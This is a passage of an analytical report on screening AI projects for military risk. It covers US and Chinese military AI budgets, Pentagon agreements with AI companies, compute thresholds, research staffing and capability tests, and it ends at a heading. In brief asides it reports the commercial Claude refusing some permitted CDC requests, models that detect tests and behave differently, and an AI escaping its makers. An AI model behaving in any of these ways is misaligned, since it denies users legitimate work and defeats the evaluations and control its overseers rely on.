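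Even if the critics are right about the moral question, a screener learns little from knowing only that a project takes military money. That test would flag a large part of Carnegie Mellon. The wording of the funding call is often public and far more informative. DARPA asked for a camera for its Mind's Eye programme in 2010. The camera had to recognise events such as a vehicle approaching a checkpoint, and it was for use on unmanned ground vehicles. A laboratory with that grant deserves a closer look than one with a general fellowship, although both would acknowledge Department of Defense funding in their papers.

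Grants are also a small part of the department's research and development spending. Widder and colleagues cite 2022 figures in which basic and applied research together made up less than 10 per cent of that spending. Basic research got about a third as much as applied research, so it made up less than 2.5 per cent of the total. Most of the rest went on prototypes and systems already in use, where a military purpose is easier to see.

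### What acknowledgements and budgets leave out

A search of acknowledgements for military funders, like the one in the AGI surveys, can wrongly flag even a paper written against military funding. It would flag *Basic Research, Lethal Effects*, for example, because Gururaja thanks the military in the acknowledgements for partly supporting his work, though he notes that the money was not specifically for this project.

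Companies raise much of their money in forms that don't reveal its purpose. A start-up that raises $50 million from venture capital firms may plan to sell to hospitals or to an air force, and it need not say which when it announces the investment. Governments increasingly act as investors too. The Department of War asked for $20 billion to support its Office of Strategic Capital, which is authorised to lend up to $200 billion to companies and projects it considers essential to defence. It also asked for $1 billion to start a National Security Investment Fund, which would invest in dual-use technologies, including AI hardware. The department intends to finance the fund from its returns after the first year, so later budget requests might not include it.

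In China, spending is spread across many suppliers. The 2,857 awards that McFaul and colleagues collected went to 1,560 organisations. A screener who checks one supplier at a time will see mostly small sums. They need to add up purchases by buyer or purpose to notice a large programme. The suppliers' ownership is also unclear. Of the 338 organisations that won at least two contracts, nearly three quarters reported no state ownership, but McFaul and colleagues think many of these almost certainly have indirect or hidden ties to the state.

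Secret spending is the most obvious gap. In the American budget overview, the Department of War requested $2.4 billion for a line called "AI-Enabled Deterrence". Outsiders can learn from the public description only that the money will accelerate "disruptive capabilities" and that the details are classified. They can't learn what the funded technology does or who is building it. The Chinese collections leave out classified documents.

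A large published figure can make work look more dangerous than it is. The overview also requests $500 million for projects meant to show how quickly the department can adopt AI. Some of that would support cyber operations and intelligence reporting, but some would go to maintenance and manufacturing with no apparent connection to weapons.

### What the United States and China spend

American budget figures are detailed, but the exact amount spent on military AI is hard to determine. CDO Magazine's *Pentagon Seeks $13.4 bn for AI and Autonomy FY 2026 Budget Request* (2025) reports that the Pentagon requested $13.4 billion for AI and autonomy for the 2026 fiscal year, its first dedicated budget line for them. Aerial drones accounted for $9.4 billion of the request. For 2027, the Department of War requested $102.5 billion for next-generation technology and autonomy, including $53.6 billion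 for drones and $46 billion for "sovereign AI infrastructure", mainly government-owned computing centres.

The two totals do not cover the same things, so the enormous apparent increase may be misleading. The 2027 drone total includes $14.4 billion for defences against drones and $13.5 billion for a logistics network of leased sites and containers. Other reports on the same budget give different totals. MeriTalk, a news site on government technology, reports $58.5 billion for AI and joint command and control combined. Defence Blog's *Defense-wide budget reveals $4.2B request* gives $4.2 billion for the computing programme that is listed at $46 billion in the overview. The lower figure comes from the defence-wide procurement list, so the rest of the money is presumably in other accounts.

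Much of this money may never arrive. The $102.5 billion is part of a $350 billion package that Congress would have to pass separately from the annual defence budget. In June, *'A terrible risk'* (Novelly, 2026) reported doubts about the package among the senators who write the defence spending bill. In November, the Republican chairman of the House Armed Services Committee said it was "not going to happen", according to *Senate appropriators unveil $1.1T Pentagon spending bill* (Newsroom America, 2026). The Senate's bill offers $6.2 billion for drones and counter-drone systems, little more than a tenth of the request (Senate Appropriations Committee, *Defense, 2027*).

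Money that Congress approves can also take a long time to reach a project. Almost a year after the previous one-off package passed, the Pentagon had committed only half of it, according to the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027*. The $13.4 billion request for 2026 is therefore probably a better guide to the present scale of American military AI than the headline figure of $102.5 billion, though both were only requests.

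China publishes a defence budget but no total for military AI. *What Does China Really Spend on its Military?* (2015), which the American think tank CSIS has kept up to date, gives the official budget for 2026 as $276.7 billion. Outside estimates are higher. In 2025 the Pentagon thought real spending might exceed the official figure by 32 to 63 per cent. One reason is that the official budget omits some military research and development, where new AI work would often appear.

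The only available total for AI alone is old. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, studied 343 AI-related contracts from 2020 and estimated that the PLA probably spent more than $1.6 billion a year on AI. Naval Technology gives the upper end of the range as $2.7 billion. CSET thought at the time that the PLA's spending roughly equalled American spending.

The newer contract data cannot replace that estimate because they are incomplete. Over a quarter of the notices list no value, some from early 2023 are missing, and all classified contracts are excluded. The awards with published values from 2023 and 2024 average about $270 million a year, a sixth of the earlier minimum, but given these gaps, the lower figure is not evidence of a cut. The number of publicly recorded AI awards rose from 1,039 in the last eight months of 2023 to 1,249 in the same months of 2024. Chinese military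 AI spending has probably grown since 2020, but nobody outside the government can say by how much.

### What a funding test can rule out

A small budget is good evidence that a group is not training a leading general model from scratch. A team with $5 million a year cannot do that on its own resources, so a screener can dismiss that concern without visiting the laboratory. The inference fails if the team has resources that its accounts do not show. A parent company may lend it computers, or the team may start from a model that it stole or that somebody else released. Government-owned data centres would make the problem worse, because a military project could use billions of dollars' worth of chips while its own budget covered little more than salaries.

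A large budget is only a reason to keep investigating a project. All five frontier laboratories pass the budget test, but their spending does not show whether a military will use the result. Civilian funding does not clear a project either, because a company can build a product with private money and later sell it to a military.

A screener can learn almost nothing from the amount of funding when a project develops software that picks targets or interprets warning signals. The danger depends on which sensors and weapons the software will control, and a project's accounts seldom include that information.

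## What does access to a military reveal?

A project's links to armed forces can show which sensors and weapons its software might control. Such links were fairly rare among AI companies in 2020, but by late 2026 most of the leading American developers had them. A screener therefore learns more from how closely a project works with a military than from whether it has any link at all.

### What a developer needs from an army

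A program that picks out armoured vehicles has to learn from pictures of them, preferably taken with the same sensors it will use in battle. Civilian developers can buy satellite images and fly their own drones, but they rarely get footage of an air-defence battery whose crew is trying to hide it.

Developers of AI weapons also need places to test them. AI models often lose accuracy quickly when conditions differ from their training data, even in ways a person would think irrelevant. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a targeting model that learned in forests and misidentifies vehicles in a desert. Training on many landscapes does not fully solve the problem. If engineers test a weapon only in temperate Europe, and keep adjusting it until it does well there, it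 may still do badly in the tropics.

Even armies are short of good data. In *War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus*, Lindsay argues that commercial AI has flourished partly because ordinary business supplies plenty of data and many chances to practise, while wars are rare and confusing. He revisits the case of David Parnas, a computer scientist who resigned in the 1980s from an advisory panel on the Strategic Defense Initiative, President Reagan's planned shield against ballistic missiles. Parnas objected that programmers would have to guess how enemy weapons behaved, and that nobody could test the system realistically before a war.

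Parnas also wrote that military software usually becomes reliable because people repair it in the field. Programmers flew to Navy ships by helicopter, and in Vietnam they left debugging notes on the walls of the trucks that carried the computers. To work this way, a developer needs a lasting relationship with the force that uses the software.

Finally, someone must connect the program to sensors and weapons, and a commander with the authority to deploy it must decide to rely on it. Access to a military matters least for cyberweapons, because a developer can rehearse an attack on copies of ordinary commercial software.

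### From a grant to a weapon

The 2020 survey of AGI projects gave an old Navy grant the same code as a contract to analyse terrorism. A screener can do better by grading military links by strength. The table lists them from weakest to strongest.

| Link | What the project usually gains | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Grant | Money, but seldom data or a user | US Navy funding for Leabra, a university model of the mind |
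| Shared author | A colleague inside a military institution | A Chinese brain-inspired AI centre's paper with military medical researchers |
| Software licence | Military users, though the developer may not know what they do | Commercial models on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's AI platform |
| Contract | A buyer with a stated need, and often some of its data | iFlytek Digital's speech translation system for China's PLA |
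| Work on classified networks | A place alongside secret data and operational software | Eight companies' agreements with the Pentagon in May 2026 |
| Control of a weapon | Sensors, a weapon, tests and a commander who can use it | Tengden's TB-001 armed drone, in PLA service |

The TB-001 drone resembles the American Reaper. Defense One (2025) describes it as one of the first known cases of a non-state-owned company supplying the PLA with a complete military system.

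The order is only a rough guide. A contractor can build a licensed model into targeting software without involving the model's developer, while a direct contract may cover only translating manuals. A screener also needs to know what the software does.

Simmons-Edler and colleagues offer a usable test for which military systems need extra oversight. A system qualifies if it depends on machine learning that brings risks specific to AI, and if that part of the system contributes to decisions or advice about lethal force, whether or not a human approves the result. The test would cover a program that recommends targets to an officer, but not one that translates radio traffic. It would also exclude many cyberweapons, which can do great damage without killing anyone directly.

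### The Pentagon's agreements with AI companies

American defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude, Anthropic's general-purpose model, since 2024, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). An appeals court order published in The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026) says the Pentagon's use that year was connected with "various military operations". Anthropic received a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and from March 2025 the Pentagon had special versions called Claude Gov.

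In July 2025 the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) announced awards to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, each worth up to $200 million (CDAO, 2025). The awards were for AI agents that carry out sequences of tasks, and CDAO wanted commercial AI for warfighting and intelligence as well as office work. A screener looking only at funding might have ignored the awards because they are small for companies that spend billions on computing.

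Agreements covering classified networks followed in May 2026. The War Department's *Classified Networks AI Agreements* lists SpaceX (which had by then absorbed xAI), OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle. The eight companies do quite different things. Nvidia mainly designs chips, and Amazon Web Services and Oracle mainly rent out computing. Reflection had not publicly released any model by July, as Senator Elizabeth Warren (2026) pointed out in a letter asking Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth why he had chosen it.

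Warren complained that the Pentagon had given Congress almost no details of the contracts beyond a general permission for lawful use. She asked whether all eight companies had the same terms and whether AI took part in selecting targets. The Pentagon had cited the 1.3 million personnel who had used GenAI.mil as evidence of success, but much of that use could have been routine, such as questions about travel expenses.

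One company has published some of its terms. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* quotes a clause in which the Pentagon accepts a ban on deliberate surveillance of Americans, including through personal data it buys. A screener cannot assume the other seven agreements contain the same clause.

### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

According to Martin (2026), in *Pentagon inks deals with AI giants, but not Anthropic*, a dispute over Anthropic's limits on military use kept it out of the eight. The company's terms for the Pentagon had always forbidden mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. By January 2026 they allowed many other uses, including offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence.

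In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop every restriction and permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept two, on autonomous killing and surveillance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous killing, and that existing law did not anticipate what AI could do in surveillance. On 24 February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told the company that no supplier would hold a veto over his department, and gave it three days to agree.

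It did not agree. President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth designated the company a supply chain risk, a label that lets the government exclude suppliers it thinks might spy or commit sabotage. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the Pentagon cancelled its contracts with the company and began removing Claude from its systems. Anthropic complained in court that the Pentagon was still requiring it to supply Claude for up to six months.

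The courts have disagreed about this. In August, Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco found that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for its criticism. She noted the government's concession that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports that in September an appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold a parallel designation under a different law. The majority accepted Hegseth's concern that an overly restricted model might shut down during an operation. Anthropic has asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thinks it probably will.

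Anthropic's refusal is better evidence of intent than a letter to a campaign group, since the company says it has lost billions of dollars in business. But the refusal covered only two uses. Without the lawsuit, few outsiders could have discovered that Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing its limits on the Pentagon and could not directly see how the Pentagon was using its model.

### Claude, Maven and the war in Iran

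The American war with Iran in 2026 showed why that matters. In April, weeks after Trump's order against Anthropic, Canadian Lawyer's *US appeals court blocks Anthropic’s request for relief from defence department’s advance* reported that Claude was being used in the war.

Claude may have been part of the Maven Smart System, a Pentagon data platform. CDAO announced in 2025 that Maven contained AI models but did not name the companies that made them, so the announcement does not establish that Claude was one of them. Simmons-Edler and colleagues list Project Maven, the programme behind the platform, among deployed systems that help with command and targeting. A model in such a system might summarise reports, rank possible targets or do both.

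The Pentagon has disclosed little about this. Warren wrote in July that it had expanded its use of AI, including in the war, without telling Congress or the public how it used these tools. She also asked how the Pentagon checked the accuracy of AI-generated targeting information.

Anthropic may not know the answer either. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California recorded that Claude Gov has a monitor that scores the risk of each prompt, but that Anthropic cannot see the scores. The government may therefore hold records that would help answer the question but that neither Anthropic nor an outside screener can read.

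Anthropic's ban on lethal autonomous warfare would not necessarily have prevented Claude from being used for targeting. A model could have suggested every target without the attack counting as autonomous, if an officer approved each strike. A screener who concluded from the ban that Claude was far from the fighting would probably have been wrong.

### Who sells AI to China's military

The best evidence on China again comes from the contract notices that McFaul and colleagues collected. They used keyword searches and language models to find the AI-related notices. The models then extracted the winners and prices, and the researchers checked a sample by hand. They credited a subsidiary's contracts to its parent company if the subsidiary's website named one. They sorted the 338 repeat winners into state-owned enterprises, research institutions and "nontraditional vendors", which are firms that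 report no state ownership.

The nontraditional vendors, firms outside the traditional defence sector, won 764 contracts. Research institutions won 423, and the study's averages imply about 410 for state-owned enterprises. The nontraditional vendors therefore won just under half of the contracts in this group and 27 per cent of all 2,857 in the collection. Their true share of the collection could be higher, because McFaul and colleagues did not classify organisations that won only one contract.

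Traditional suppliers were more prominent when measured by contract value. In the notices that gave prices, state-owned enterprises won $242.9 million, while nontraditional vendors won $100.8 million, about a quarter of the total for the 338 organisations. The average contract for a state-owned enterprise was worth more than four times as much as the average for a nontraditional vendor.

The category of nontraditional vendors is loose. Its most successful member, iFlytek Digital, won 20 contracts, including one for decision-support software. Yet until 2021 it belonged to iFlytek, a speech recognition company that helped build China's surveillance systems, and its new owners included iFlytek executives. A screener who checked only current ownership records might treat the two firms as unrelated.

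The newcomers seem to be there because the PLA wants them. Probasco and colleagues found that the PLA's requests describe sensitive capabilities in surprising detail. They think the PLA does this to reach commercial suppliers who would not otherwise know what it needs.

The Chinese Academy of Sciences hosted the two Chinese projects that the 2020 survey flagged for their military ties. The academy and its affiliates won 92 AI-related PLA contracts in 2023 and 2024. Most of the contracts had no known connection with the two projects, but they suggest that a project's weak military ties can sometimes lead a screener to a host institution with much stronger ones.

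### When most leading developers have a link

A sign helps a screener only if it is more common among dangerous projects than harmless ones. In terms of odds:

Odds of danger after finding a link = odds before × (share of dangerous projects with a link ÷ share of harmless projects with a link)

If 60 per cent of dangerous projects have a military contract and only 10 per cent of harmless ones do, finding a contract makes the odds that a project is dangerous six times higher. If the shares are 95 and 90 per cent, finding one raises the odds by only about 6 per cent, which hardly justifies the search. These percentages are invented, but military ties have become more common among the leading American developers. Four of the five laboratories at the frontier of computing power received Pentagon awards in July 2025. The fifth, Meta, makes a model that a defence contractor has adapted for military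 use.

Access to a military has lost less of its value as a sign among small companies. Most start-ups that make vision software have never worked with an army, so one that tests its product on a missile range still stands out.

A screener has to compare how deep the leading developers' access to the military goes. Useful evidence includes job advertisements for engineers with security clearances who will work alongside military units, contracts that mention particular sensors or weapons, and a developer's own account of what it forbids. But the most important details are usually classified, as Warren found when she asked for them. A screener may learn that four companies have access to classified networks but not which of them helps choose targets.

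Current contracts are also a poor guide to current use. After March 2026, a list of Pentagon suppliers would have shown Anthropic as excluded, although the military was reportedly still using its model, Claude, in a war. Other defence contractors had built Claude into their products, and cancelling an agreement does not immediately remove it from all of them.

### Civilian projects that a state could take over

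A project with no military link today may acquire one by force, and Turchin and Denkenberger illustrate this danger with the Manhattan Project. They add that an AI that cooperates with its makers would advance faster than one that has to escape them, and that the makers most interested in worldwide power would probably be military.

The second argument is weak, because a civilian company whose AI cooperates would have the same advantage. The historical comparison is also inexact, because in 1942 no private firm was selling atomic energy to millions of customers, and many of the scientists were willing to join a wartime programme. Engineers at a seized AI company could resign, and the government would need many of them to keep the systems running. Turchin and Denkenberger also assumed that the main American technology companies had no direct connection with the military, which is no longer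 true.

Still, at the meeting in February 2026, Hegseth warned Anthropic that he might force it to supply Claude without its restrictions. He would have declared Claude essential to national security and used the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law that lets the government direct private production for national defence.

He excluded Anthropic instead, and within about two months the Pentagon had agreements with eight other companies. Even after the order against Anthropic, the department kept negotiating and told the company that the two sides were "very close". This suggests that a government will usually prefer buying to seizing as long as several suppliers have similar products. Seizure becomes more likely if one developer gets far ahead and refuses to sell, so a screener should pay more attention to an unlinked project the further it leads its rivals.

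Adopting a civilian model can also require technical changes. In 2025 the commercial version of Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency, and Anthropic had to work with the government to fix the problem. A military that takes a model without its developer's help may face similar refusals. It can avoid much of this difficulty by using a model whose inner workings it can change.

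### Models that anyone can download

A military can download an open-weight model, run it on its own computers and retrain it on its own data without signing a contract or telling the developer. A civilian developer's lack of access to military data, test ranges and weapons doesn't prevent military use, because the military already has them.

Developers in both China and the United States have adapted Meta's Llama for military use. Chinese researchers, including some from the PLA's Academy of Military Science, built a tool called ChatBIT on a version of Llama. Meta's terms forbade military use at the time, but apparently this did not stop them. In the United States, the contractor Scale AI made Defense Llama for command, targeting and summarising reports. Using public information up to 2024, Simmons-Edler and colleagues list both systems as demonstrated but not deployed.

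The practice has since become more commercial. The private Chinese company 100 Trust, which is cleared for classified projects, has won some of the PLA's largest contracts for integrating models from DeepSeek, a Chinese developer that publishes its model weights. A screener looking for links between DeepSeek and the PLA might find none in these contracts, because 100 Trust is the supplier.

An open-weight model may be less capable than the best closed ones, but many military jobs, such as translating messages or summarising reports, do not need the best model. A military with enough chips and good engineers can therefore use a published model for many tasks, whatever its developer thinks about weapons.

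Checking the developers of open-weight models for military links is of limited use. A screener would do better to look for the companies that adapt these models for armies, because those companies need data, clearances and connections to weapons that the original developers don't. They can be small and little known, and may never train a large model of their own.

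## Can an outsider tell whether a project is technically capable?

A company that adapts a published model for an army needs much less technical ability than the laboratory that trained the model. An outsider therefore has to decide what a project would need to do before asking whether it can. The outsider might then check whether the project has a workable approach, skilled people, compute, data, and demonstrated results. Outsiders can at least estimate the numbers of chips and staff, but judging whether the approach will work requires expertise, and experts often disagree.

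### Judging the approach

Fitzgerald and colleagues settled for judging projects by size in their 2020 survey partly because projects often do not report how talented their staff are, how much money and computing power they have, or how well they are managed. Better disclosure would have supplied that information, but it would not have shown whether a project's technical approach was viable, because researchers did not understand that question well and disagreed about the answer.

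In 2020, some researchers thought that AGI needed different algorithms from deep learning, so experts would have given a screener conflicting advice about whether to watch the large deep learning laboratories or the two large brain-simulation projects. Neither project has since produced a rival to the leading models.

This disagreement matters less when a project copies a method that already works. A screener can assume that a well-equipped group training a large transformer has a workable approach. A group with an unusual idea is much harder to assess. None of the unusual approaches on the 2020 list has yet led to a leading model, but the same was true of deep learning for most of its history.

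Reading a project's code helps only a little. In 2020, 33 of the 72 projects had put at least some of their code online. An expert could have worked out what that code did, but not how much better the program would become with a thousand times more computing power. The leading companies also keep some of their methods secret. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) notes that a frontier company may make discoveries that never spread to the rest of the industry, so an outsider who relies on published papers may be judging such a company without knowing its best ideas.

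### What a compute threshold catches

Regulators have mostly measured compute instead of judging approaches. The European Union's AI Act classifies general-purpose models with high-impact capabilities as models "with systemic risk". The law presumes that a model has such capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (FLOP), the basic arithmetic steps of computing, according to the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 51*.

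Crossing the threshold creates only a presumption, which companies may contest, according to *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025). The European Commission can also designate a model below the threshold. The criteria it must consider include the model's number of parameters (the values it learns in training) and the quality or size of its training data, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Criteria for the designation of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk*. The Act requires the Commission to change the threshold when better algorithms or hardware make that necessary.

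A small laboratory could not reach the European threshold of 10^25 operations on its own machines. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, calculate that 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in mid-2025, would take 7.3 days to perform 10^22 operations if they ran efficiently. At that rate, they would take 20 years to reach the threshold.

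By about mid-2025, Epoch AI had identified 33 publicly disclosed models that had probably exceeded the threshold, and another 22 that it thought were below it but could not rule out. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* forecasts that between 103 and 306 models will exceed it by the end of 2028. The table shows where some well-known models fall relative to the threshold.

| Model or training run | Operations (FLOP) | Source of estimate |
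|---|---|---|
| About a week on 16 H100 chips | 10^22 | Scher and colleagues |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 4 × 10^24 | Scher and colleagues |
| gpt-oss-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI | 5 × 10^24 | Scher and colleagues |
| *European threshold* | *10^25* | |
| GPT-4 | 2.1 × 10^25 | Epoch AI |
| Llama 3.1-405B | 3.8 × 10^25 | Epoch AI |
| Grok-3 | 4.6 × 10^26 | Epoch AI |

The European threshold of 10^25 training operations is a crude sign of military danger, because it catches models that may pose little danger and misses some highly capable ones. Epoch AI's list of 33 models above the threshold includes Sora and Veo, which generate video, and a model from the Saudi oil company Aramco. DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120B were close to the frontier in 2025 but used half the threshold or less. DeepSeek-V3 took 2.79 million hours of chip time, according to *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025), while Llama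 3.1-405B took 30.84 million hours on better chips and performed no better. Some people doubt DeepSeek's figures, but the gap would be large even if its true chip time were several times higher. Scher and colleagues would ban new training above 10^24 operations, a tenth of the European figure.

Outsiders often have to guess how much compute was used to train a model. If a developer publishes the model's size and the amount of training data, or the number of chips and how long they ran, Epoch AI can calculate the total. Otherwise, it usually estimates the total from the model's test scores, using the relationship between scores and compute in models whose compute is known. When Epoch AI tested this method on models with known compute, the estimates were wrong by a factor of 2.2 on average. It estimated that Alibaba's Qwen-2.5 72B used 1.5 × 10^25 operations, which is above the European line,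 but the true figure was 7.9 × 10^24, which is below it.

A regulator can use estimates of compute based on test scores to decide which companies to question. These estimates are less useful to a screener who wants to know what a model can do, because the test scores are already evidence of that. Converting the scores into compute and then inferring capability from the compute only adds error.

### Could a small team make the important discoveries?

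A group far below any threshold might invent a method that lets it do more with the chips it has. Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, tried to measure how much compute such inventions take. He listed 36 innovations for the main phase of training that were used in Meta's Llama 3 or in DeepSeek-V3. For each one, he added up the operations in the original paper's experiments and noted how much computing hardware the researchers had.

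He found that limiting each group to eight H100s would have ruled out only about half of the innovations, as would limiting total operations to the number used to train GPT-2, a language model from 2019. The transformer was developed through experiments totalling 4 × 10^19 operations on a single machine with eight older chips, which together had less than a tenth of the computing power of one H100.

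The figure for total operations is more reliable than the one for hardware, because Barnett's table gives the hardware for only 23 of the 36 innovations. Of those 23, 13 used less than eight H100s' worth. Of the 13 innovations with no hardware figure, nine took more than 6 × 10^22 operations. Eight H100s running at full speed would need at least three months to do that many, so most of the nine probably used more hardware than that. A group with eight H100s could therefore probably have developed somewhat under half of the 36 innovations.

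Barnett also counted only published experiments, which leaves out the compute used on the many ideas that fail. But people with few chips would probably use them more carefully, so researchers may have used more compute than they needed. Either way, requirements are rising by a factor of about 2.5 a year among innovations that needed a significant number of operations. If the trends continue, the typical innovation of 2028 will take about 1,000 H100s.

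Inventing a method is different from getting the full benefit of it. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, were not replying to Barnett, but their results limit what a screener can conclude from his. They compared methods by how much compute each needs to reach the same performance:

Gain = compute the old method needs ÷ compute the new method needs

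If the gain is 10, the new method does the same job with a tenth of the compute. Earlier work usually treated each method's gain as fixed. Gundlach and colleagues tested whether the gain changes as models get bigger.

They first took a small transformer and swapped its components one at a time for older versions, measuring how much extra compute it needed. Most changes made less than a twofold difference. They then trained two families of models at a range of sizes, one of transformers and one of LSTMs, an older type of network that transformers replaced. The transformer was 7.9 times as efficient at reaching a fairly easy level of performance and 29 times as efficient at reaching a harder one. Extrapolating to 2023 training budgets, they estimated that switching to an early form of transformer gave a 352-fold gain in efficiency.

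The other innovation whose benefit grew with scale was Chinchilla scaling, a rule for dividing compute between a larger model and more training data, named after the model that introduced it. It contributed a further 3.7-fold gain. Everything else that Gundlach and colleagues included contributed a combined 2.6-fold gain. Multiplying all these gains gives a total of about 3,360-fold at 2023 compute budgets. At a very small scale of 10^16 operations, the total might be only 20-fold.

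These large numbers are uncertain. The biggest model in the experiments had 29 million parameters, while leading models have hundreds of billions or more, and a small error in the measured trend would greatly change the extrapolated gain. Gundlach and colleagues also found only two innovations that depend on scale in this way, and neither is useless at small scale. The transformer was already much better than the LSTM in their small experiments.

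Both innovations also appear in Barnett's list. The work behind Chinchilla scaling took about 10^23 operations, more than 2,000 times as many as the transformer. So of the two most valuable discoveries, only the transformer was within reach of a small university group. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, adds that many ideas look good in small experiments and then disappoint in large ones. A small team may therefore not know whether it has found something important until it gets more chips, and an outsider is unlikely to know sooner.

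Another reason not to dismiss groups with few chips is that past progress may be a poor guide to what they could achieve. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) accepts the finding of Gundlach and colleagues but suggests that developers may have found methods that work best at large scale because their budgets were growing. Barnett similarly expects that researchers under strict limits would look for methods that suit small systems. Nobody has tested this idea on a national programme short of chips.

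A screener can reasonably conclude that a small team with little compute might invent something important but is unlikely to build a leading general system on its own. That judgement should change if the team gains access to a large data centre, or if someone with one adopts its idea.

### Counting the researchers

Scher and colleagues estimate that the top AI companies together have about 5,000 technical researchers. The contributors named in public documents for six models add up to 2,708, including 470 for GPT-5 and 199 for DeepSeek-V3. They raised this total to account for other developers, such as Anthropic and xAI, that do not publish enough detail to count their contributors. Probably only hundreds of researchers are critical to frontier work. David Luan, who ran Amazon's AGI laboratory in 2025, said there were fewer than 150 people he would trust with an enormous computing budget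 to develop a frontier model.

Wider definitions give much larger numbers. About 70,000 people attend the top AI conferences, and millions or tens of millions have at least basic technical knowledge of AI. Scher considers tens of thousands a reasonable estimate of the researchers who matter to frontier development. A screener looking for a general system can concentrate on the smaller groups. But almost any competent engineer can write simple drone software, so a screener can learn little from such a project's staff list about whether it could succeed.

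Estimates of how many technical staff a project has can be very uncertain, even for a single company. *How much technical talent is there?* (2026) estimates research staff from LinkedIn profiles, using keyword searches and language models. Mistral, a French AI developer, had 440 people on LinkedIn. Six ways of counting its machine-learning researchers gave answers from 32 to 100, but the final estimate was 27, with a likely range of 12 to 57. Researchers at a military laboratory would be harder to count, because people who do classified work may leave it off their profiles.

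AI systems that do research will make these counts less useful. Scher expects them to do a large share, perhaps all, of AI research within several years. A project now needs both experts and compute. Once AI can replace the experts, a project with enough chips could run many copies of a capable model and employ hardly anyone. These copies are harder to detect than human researchers, especially if the model is small enough to run on consumer hardware.

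How much this would help a small project depends on what limits research. If the main shortage is skilled labour, a few people with a good model could catch up quickly. If it is compute for experiments, the extra researchers would spend much of their time waiting for chips. Scher notes that nobody has publicly settled which is the main shortage. In either case, a screener would have to look less at staff numbers and more at the chips and models a project can use.

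### What test results can show

A project's results are the most direct evidence of what it can do. To test for dangerous capabilities, evaluators give a model a harmful task, such as breaking into a practice computer network, in a safe setting and record whether it succeeds. In October 2026, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese developer Z.ai was the highest-scoring open-weight model on the cybersecurity index in Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. Anyone with suitable computers can repeat tests on an open-weight model.

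METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, measures a more general capability. It finds out how long various tasks, mostly in software, take a skilled person. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time. METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (2026) reports time horizons of up to 27 hours for the best public models on its newer, harder tasks. A long time horizon suggests that a model could carry out much of a complicated cyber operation without help. It is weaker evidence of how well a model could advise a general, because war plans, unlike METR's tasks, usually don't have answers that somebody can check.

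Evaluators need access to a model to test it. Companies often grant them access or release the model publicly, but a military laboratory has little reason to do either. Scher points out that tests cannot work when development is entirely secret. A company's public models show only the least it can do, since it may have better ones it has not released.

A good score is more informative than a bad one. If a model breaks into the practice network, it has the ability to do so. If it fails, it might still succeed with better instructions, more time, or extra training by another team. Some models also detect when they are being tested and may behave differently. Scher concludes that scores can justify further investigation but cannot settle what a model is able to do.

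### The dispute over perplexity

In late 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic disagreed about whether one number could track the capability of leading models. OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman wanted laboratories to agree on limits to how far AI may surpass people, and to raise each limit only after developers had shown adequate safeguards. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026) reports that they suggested measuring this by perplexity, an idea from OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki.

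Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. The model reads a passage and, before each new word or part of a word, assigns a probability to what comes next. If p₁ to pₙ are the probabilities it gave to the n pieces that actually followed, then:

Perplexity = (1 / (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ))^(1/n)

A model that always gave the right piece of text a probability of one half would have a perplexity of 2, as if it were choosing between two equally likely options each time. Lower is better, and a perfect predictor would score 1. Perplexity is appealing because it is precise and needs no human grader, and because language models have generally become more useful as their predictions improved.

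Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied within days in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He published Anthropic's own figures and offered to work with OpenAI, but argued that perplexity leaves out much of what makes a model capable and is easy to game. He also thought a limit would push laboratories towards more reinforcement learning, which can make a model better at completing tasks without improving its text prediction. A laboratory could therefore stay within the limit while its models became more dangerous.

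The measure would be even less useful to someone screening military projects. The score depends on the text, as Gundlach and colleagues point out, so two developers can be compared only if both use the same passages. An outsider would also need the probabilities from inside the model, or would have to trust the developer to report them, and a government building a secret system would provide neither the access nor the report. Perplexity on text also doesn't measure how well a program picks out vehicles in video.

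### A targeting tool

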